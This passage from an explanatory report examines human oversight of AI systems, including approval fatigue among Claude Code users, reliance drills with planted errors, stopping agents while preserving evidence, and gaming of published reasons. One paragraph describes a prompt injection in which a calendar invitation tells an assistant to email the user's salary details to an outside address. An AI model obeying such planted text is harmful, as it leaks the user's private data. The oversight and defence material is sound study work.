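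In a logic experiment with 249 people, a tutorial helped those who had misjudged their own performance, reducing their average error in judging it from 1.67 to 1.14. It did not measurably improve their answers when the AI was wrong (estimated change −1.4 percentage points, interval −8.9 to +6.0). Liu had already examined all these datasets while developing his measures, so the results are exploratory.

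The form of the advice may matter more. In an experiment with several interface designs, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people followed right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often when the AI asked them questions. Text explanations and a display of past performance made little difference. The benefits office could ask the reviewer "Which savings ceiling applied on the date of this claim?" before showing her the model's answer. That question would direct her to the regulations, where she could find the error.

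### How people supervise agents

Supervising an AI agent involves many small decisions about whether to let it act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people do this in Claude Code, a program in which the company's models write and run software. By default, users approve each action. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

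Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder gave less weight to the interruptions, reporting that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Either reading is possible, because the data include the number of interruptions but not whether they came at the right moment. If one turn in 100 contains a harmful action, a user who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching every harmful action or, if she interrupts at random, about one in eleven.

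The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. People who reach 750 sessions are self-selected, so the comparison does not show that the same person changes in this way. On Anthropic's general programming interface, people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones, where mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. In another analysis, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the subject, but a successful session may still contain a risky action that nobody noticed.

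### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions in a row may stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. A later count found 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. To detect it, somebody has to know which requests should have been refused.

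Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people refuse dangerous permission requests. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the classifier had let through.

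The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may be more careful in real projects. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic was also comparing people with a feature it was about to make the default in its own product, and it published no figure for harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

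Fatigue probably depends on how many requests people see and how much each one matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A benefits office could ask a caseworker to approve an agent's plan for a whole batch of corrections, then interrupt her only for payments and deletions.

### The case against mandated oversight

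*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency that could not justify letting a model refuse benefits unsupervised can buy the same model, assign a caseworker to oversee it and call the system safe. The vendor and the agency can then avoid responsibility for any harm the system causes.

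*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed when something goes wrong, even if she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Blame fell this way after a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) notes that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that police called the crash "entirely avoidable" if the person at the wheel had been watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three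 years' probation. She was at fault for not watching, but her job was to sit for hours in a car that hardly ever needed her, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. But they argue that an organisation can design and evaluate oversight like any other safety measure. In their template, the organisation records who monitors which signals, how often, by what rule they decide and what they can then do. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could fall between two official overseers. The template can therefore help find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether it reduces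 errors. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms and found that few evaluated them under realistic conditions or linked a system's warnings to the people accountable for it.

Green's remedy is compatible with this reply. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. A duty like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight, answers his objection only if there are consequences when the oversight fails a test. If the benefits office finds that its reviewers catch only 14% of wrongful refusals, it should stop counting them as a safeguard and either find another or stop letting the model refuse claims.

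### Drills with planted errors

Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice to see whether people reject them. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to give a false but convincing answer. Before the drill, the investigator chooses a mistake that is serious but not obvious and assesses the risk. Afterwards, the investigator checks for harm, debriefs the participants and offers those who missed the mistake training that starts with a simple warning.

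An unannounced drill during real work gives the most realistic result but could harm someone if nobody catches the mistake. Where that risk is too great, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would limit drills to a separate training environment. They also warn that drills may make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or lead them to use unmonitored AI tools. Their paper proposes the drills but does not report a trial of them.

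The benefits office can avoid the risk to claimants by planting invented claims. Some should contain a misread figure and others a refusal under the repealed savings ceiling, because a reviewer who is good at spotting scanning errors may still miss an outdated rule. The office should also include claims that the model decided correctly, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting every decision. The test needs enough planted errors to give a reliable result. If one reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true rate could be from 46% to 88%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. If the whole team catches 70 of 100, the range is 60% to 79%, which is narrow enough for the office to use the team's rate as h in its calculations.

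A drill can also measure how quickly people stop the system. On an ordinary working day, the office feeds its monitor an invented result of 60 errors in 500 claims. It records when the alert appears, when somebody opens it, when a person with authority decides, and when the payment service stops releasing letters. The office can then see where the delay arises. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, most of the delay came after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, so faster alerts would not have helped much.

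The slowest drill matters more than the average. Suppose nine drills take 20 minutes each, and the tenth takes two days because the only person who can authorise a stop is on leave. The median is 20 minutes and the mean is about five hours, but at the post-reform rate the model would wrongly refuse nearly 70 people in those two days. The office can prevent this delay by naming a deputy who can also authorise a stop.

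## Conflicts among the three requirements, and their cost

Interruptibility, contestability and auditability depend on one another, but they also compete for the same time, data and staff. If a mother appeals against the refusal of her benefit claim, the reviewer needs a record of the savings ceiling the model applied. An operator who wants to stop the model needs evidence that something is wrong and how far the fault extends. An audit leads to a correction only if somebody has the power to stop the model and pay the arrears.

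Surapani and colleagues argue that contestability depends on the audit layer, which records what happened, and not on the enforcement layer, which blocks actions. In their example, a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check outside the assistant blocks the email and records the task the user gave, the action the assistant attempted and the text that prompted it. The user needs this record to judge whether the block was correct, and can then confirm it or allow the email once.

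Surapani and colleagues did not test this claim, and it covers only half of what an appeal needs. If the mother wins, the enforcement layer must ensure that the payment service pays her and that the model does not refuse her again at the next renewal. Still, the records are often missing. In a 2026 industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

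Good records also let staff stop only part of the system. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that failing to grasp an incident's scope can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". In the benefits office, stopping the whole system leaves about 7,010 eligible people waiting each week. Suppose the records show that the 140 new wrongful refusals all come from parents with savings between €12,000 and €16,000, and that this group makes 160 claims a week. Staff can decide all 160 themselves. If they decide correctly, wrongful refusals fall from 240 to 100 and nobody has to wait.

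### Stopping quickly and keeping the evidence

Suppose an office's payment agent starts paying the wrong people, six a minute. Terminating it stops the payments but also clears its working memory, which might have shown why it chose those people. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a best-practice guide for the internet, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise operators to finish collecting evidence before shutting a system down. If saving the memory takes five minutes, following this advice allows 30 more wrong payments.

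*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts the guide's order of collection to AI systems, starting with what disappears soonest. The system may overwrite processor memory before it finishes a single request. The context window, which is all the text available to the model, usually disappears when the request ends unless the office logs it. The model's weights and training data are the most stable evidence and often the most informative, but the supplier of a rented model usually holds both.

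The office can avoid most of the conflict by first cutting the agent off from the payment service, then saving its state, and finally terminating the agent. Even cutting off access can have side effects. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the operator has to disable that task beforehand.

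This sequence does not help if the agent can do serious harm by other routes, because the agent must then be stopped first. The saved state also may not explain the fault, because a replay may not reproduce it.

### People left without a decision

A stop can also prevent people from appealing, because a claimant who is still waiting has no decision to challenge. Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the stop if the service has to continue. The benefits office has a replacement for only 500 of its 10,000 weekly claims.

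One partial remedy is to treat four weeks without an answer as a refusal, so that the claimant can appeal to a reviewer. The number of reviewers would stay the same, however. If 5% of the 9,500 people appealed, their 475 appeals would take up nearly all the staff's time. Claimants who know how to appeal would then move ahead of those who don't, regardless of need.

### Complete logs and private data

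Logging every context window would preserve evidence before a stop, and keeping every scanned form would let a reviewer see when the scanner had misread a figure. But after a year the office would hold 520,000 claims with incomes, bank details and children's names, and many would include details of a partner who never applied. Surapani and colleagues describe such a complete log as a high-value target for attackers.

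The office can encrypt the most sensitive fields separately, require two officials to approve access to a form, and delete forms after a set time. Somebody must still hold the keys, so a thief who obtains them can read whatever the office has kept.

Deletion also destroys evidence. Suppose the office deletes its records after 26 weeks and discovers the effect of the eligibility reform a year after it began. By then it has lost the records of 26 × 140 = 3,640 additional wrongful refusals. A compromise is to delete the scans once the deadline for appeals has passed, but keep a short record of the savings, number of children, decision, model version and rules in force for five years. That would be enough to find the 3,640 parents, but not a claimant whose savings the scanner had misread.

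Deletion is also awkward in a hash chain, because nobody can verify a link once its record is deleted. The office can avoid this by putting only a hash of each form into the chain and storing the form elsewhere. But if a record is short, someone may be able to guess it from its hash. If it contains only a name and savings below €50,000, anyone who knows the name can hash all 50,000 possible amounts to find the match. To prevent this, the office can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number along with the form. The chain then still proves that a record existed, but no longer proves what was in it.

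A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, the office could use one to prove that a caseworker had approved every refusal without identifying any claimant. Surapani and colleagues say it is still unclear which claims such proofs could cover, and at what cost, when several agents pass a task along.

### Published reasons and gaming

People can use an explanation to change a model's inputs. Suppose the office also has a fraud model that flags claims in which the name on the gas bill differs from the claimant's. Each week it flags 400 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent. The other 9,600 claims include 80 frauds. The office publishes the reason for these flags, and 90 of the 120 fraudsters start submitting a bill with the right name.

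| | Claims | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched bill, before | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Mismatched bill, after | 310 | 30 | 10% |
| Other claims, before | 9,600 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Other claims, after | 9,690 | 170 | 1.8% |

The model now catches 30 frauds instead of 120, although the number of frauds has not changed. A monitor of the inputs would show fewer mismatched bills, which the office might take for good news. In the recorded data, gaming also changes P(y|x), because the model receives only what claimants submit, and the same bill now implies a different probability of fraud. These data therefore do not fit the result by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, cited in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), that gaming changes only P(x) while real improvement also changes P(y|x).

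Honest advice can cause drift too. If a lender tells refused applicants to pay off their credit cards and thousands do so, low card debt may become a weaker predictor of repayment. A model retrained on the new data might then refuse people who followed the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* looks for advice that the lender will still reward after the data and the best model have changed.

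Secrecy is not a good general remedy. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that an algorithm can become less accurate when people know how it works, but that full opacity can also harm the institution using it. The benefits office has little to hide about eligibility, because the rules are already public. For fraud checks, it could give each accused claimant the evidence in her own case without publishing the full list of warning signs, though advisers who compare the evidence from enough cases will still work out much of that list.

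Other remedies change the decision rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomising decisions can make them harder to game, but warns that regulation may limit the use of randomness. A public office could hardly approve one of two identical claimants and refuse the other at random. It could randomly choose whose documents to verify, although verification takes staff time and bothers honest people.

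*Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) shows that a rule with two thresholds can make middling scores unattractive, so that people sort themselves into more clearly separated groups. Under such a rule, a better score does not always bring a better outcome, which may deter cheating but would be hard to defend in a refusal letter. Both results are theoretical.

### Checks and delay

The checkpoint that Nian and colleagues describe had a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of its checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a fuller check of whether an action fits the user's task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For an agent making 200 calls in sequence, an 8.3-millisecond check on each call adds less than two seconds, while a 300-millisecond check adds a minute.

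False alarms may cause longer delays. At the checkpoint's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, a task with 200 harmless calls triggers an average of 2.4 false alarms. If the errors are independent, about 9% of such tasks finish without one. If a caseworker needs five minutes to clear each alarm, the average task takes 12 minutes longer.

A partial remedy is to give routine calls a quick check and risky ones a full check. According to Surapani and colleagues, an attacker could then overload the full check with borderline calls or try to fool the software that sorts the calls. Storing earlier answers also saves time, but a permission that was correct before the reform may be wrong after it.

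### Measured costs

The available figures come from different systems, so they do not add up to the price of any one design.

| Cost | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for a check before an action | 8.3 ms median | Nian and colleagues |
| Time to write a tamper-evident record | 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain logging | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Storage per record | 512 bytes, against 272 for plain logging | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
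| Computing power for monitoring | An estimated 20% on top of what the monitored models use | Help Net Security, on OpenAI |
| Labour to reconstruct an incident | Three investigators for six days, plus $400,000 of computing credits | Wijk and colleagues |
| Lost working time | An 11-day pause | The Tribune, on OpenAI |
| Accuracy of people working with AI | 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone | Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone |

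A year of the benefits office's decisions, at 512 bytes each, would take up about 270 megabytes. Adding a two-megabyte scan of every form would bring the total to about one terabyte, which is still cheap to store. Labour costs much more, because a person has to read the records, decide the appeals and check the random samples.

None of these figures measures the harm to people waiting for a stopped service, the staff time an appeals service needs, or the accuracy lost while a good model is out of use. The benefits office's figures for all three are invented.

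### The argument from accuracy

With costs like these, an office might prefer to leave a sufficiently accurate model alone. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- The model makes fewer mistakes than staff on test data.
- The test data still describe the claims that arrive.
- All mistakes are equally bad.
- Only the number of mistakes matters.

If all four are true, people who override the model or hear appeals against it usually replace a better decision with a worse one.

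The example of the benefits office at launch supports this view. Assume again that staff correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see and spoil 5% of the right ones. If they reviewed all 10,000 claims, they would correct 420 errors and introduce 470, raising the error rate from 6% to 6.5%. Reviews meant to protect claimants would therefore add 50 mistakes a week. Appeals also mainly help people who can write a convincing letter, whereas a more accurate model can help a farm worker who never appeals.

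If the test data use past staff decisions as the right answers, the comparison counts every disagreement as the model's error, even when the staff were wrong. But appeals can reduce errors even when the model is more accurate than staff on average, because claimants do not appeal at random. At launch, 10 of the 48 weekly appeals are justified. Staff would correct 7 of those and wrongly reverse about 2 of the other 38. At the same appeal rates, appeals would add more errors than they removed only if fewer than about 28 of the 2,000 refusals were wrong.

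Drift undermines the second premise. After the reform, reviewing every claim would cut the error rate from 11% to about 7.8%, even though reviewers added errors at launch. An office that had dropped its checks because the model was accurate would no longer know how accurate it was.

The mistakes aren't equally bad either. Suppose the present model makes 600 errors a week at launch, including 100 wrongful refusals, and a supplier offers one that makes 500, including 300 wrongful refusals. The new model is more accurate, but it does more harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. An average can also hide how badly the model handles farm workers' claims, nearly half of which it gets wrong after the change in income reporting.

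The last premise would be doubtful even if the model never made mistakes. A claimant who was rightly refused still has reason to want an explanation, a chance to give her side, and an answer from someone accountable, and Article 22 of the GDPR makes no exception for accurate models.

Hearings do take time from other people's claims. The 38 unjustified appeals a week use reviews that might otherwise have prevented about 7 wrong decisions among the doubtful claims. Whether hearings are still justified is a question about rights, which accuracy figures cannot settle.

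The argument is a good reason to stop as few claims as possible, but it doesn't justify removing the switch or the appeal.

### A complete design for the benefits office

The office can prepare a response to each kind of failure before it happens.

| Trigger | Fallback | Records to keep | Appeal route | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature announces new rules | Staff decide the claims that the change affects | Both sets of rules and a list of affected claims | Staff reopen wrongful refusals without waiting for appeals | Head of policy |
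| Staff find 20 errors in 200 random claims | An official looks for the cause; if she has not found it in a day, the model may grant but not refuse | The checked claims and their right answers | Appeal to a reviewer, with a decision in four weeks | Duty manager or deputy |
| The supplier changes the model that reads letters | The old version, or staff for urgent letters if it is gone | Model identifiers and both versions' output on stored letters | The same, with the original letter in the file | Head of technology |
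| The model or its log fails | No refusals; provisional payment for urgent claims | A local copy of each claim | The same; four weeks' silence counts as a refusal | Duty manager or deputy |

The switch is in the service that releases letters and payments, and the duty manager can use it without asking anyone. An appeals officer from outside the claims department can overturn any refusal. If an agent misbehaves, staff cut off its payments, save its state and then terminate it.

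The design has to fit within 500 reviews a week. In an ordinary week, staff could spend 50 on appeals, 200 on random claims and 250 on the most doubtful claims. If those 250 contain 90 errors, staff correct about 110 errors in all, compared with 150 if they had spent every review on doubtful claims. Hearing appeals and estimating the error rate therefore leave about 40 more errors uncorrected each week.

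The threshold of 20 errors comes from the same cost calculation as 45 in 500. It would cause about one false alarm a year and detect the effect of the reform in about seven weeks out of ten. The announcement of the reform is a faster trigger. Staff take over the 160 claims from parents in the new savings band, using reviews they would otherwise spend on doubtful claims. The model's error rate on the remaining claims is then 9.8%, just inside the 10% limit. The model still pays 360 people whose partners earn too much, and will until the office collects data on partners' earnings and retrains it.

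### When a decision has to come within a second

Suppose the office uses the same design to pay for prescriptions at pharmacy tills, where the model must answer within a second. Staff can't decide the doubtful cases while the customer waits, so the system needs an automatic fallback for when the model abstains. It could pay for the medicine and leave staff to check the claim later. If 500 requests a week are doubtful, half of those come from ineligible people and a prescription costs €15, this fallback wastes €3,750 a week. Refusing would save that money, but some people would go without their medicine, and a later refund would not undo the harm.

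The checks before each payment have to fit into the same second as the model and the network. If those take 600 milliseconds, one 23-millisecond check fits easily, but two 300-millisecond checks do not. A request for a person's approval never fits. The till can write its record locally and send it to the central log afterwards, but a broken till might then lose its last few records.

Stopping has to be partly automatic too. Software could switch the tills to the fallback if refusals doubled within ten minutes. This check could not detect a reform that left the refusal rate unchanged, and making decisions faster would not help the office learn the right answers any sooner. The office would therefore have to program each reform's date into the tills in advance, so that they stopped refusing affected customers from that day.

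The weekly random checks, the contents of the records and the people responsible can stay the same. The appeal can too, provided the till prints the reason for a refusal and the address for appeals.
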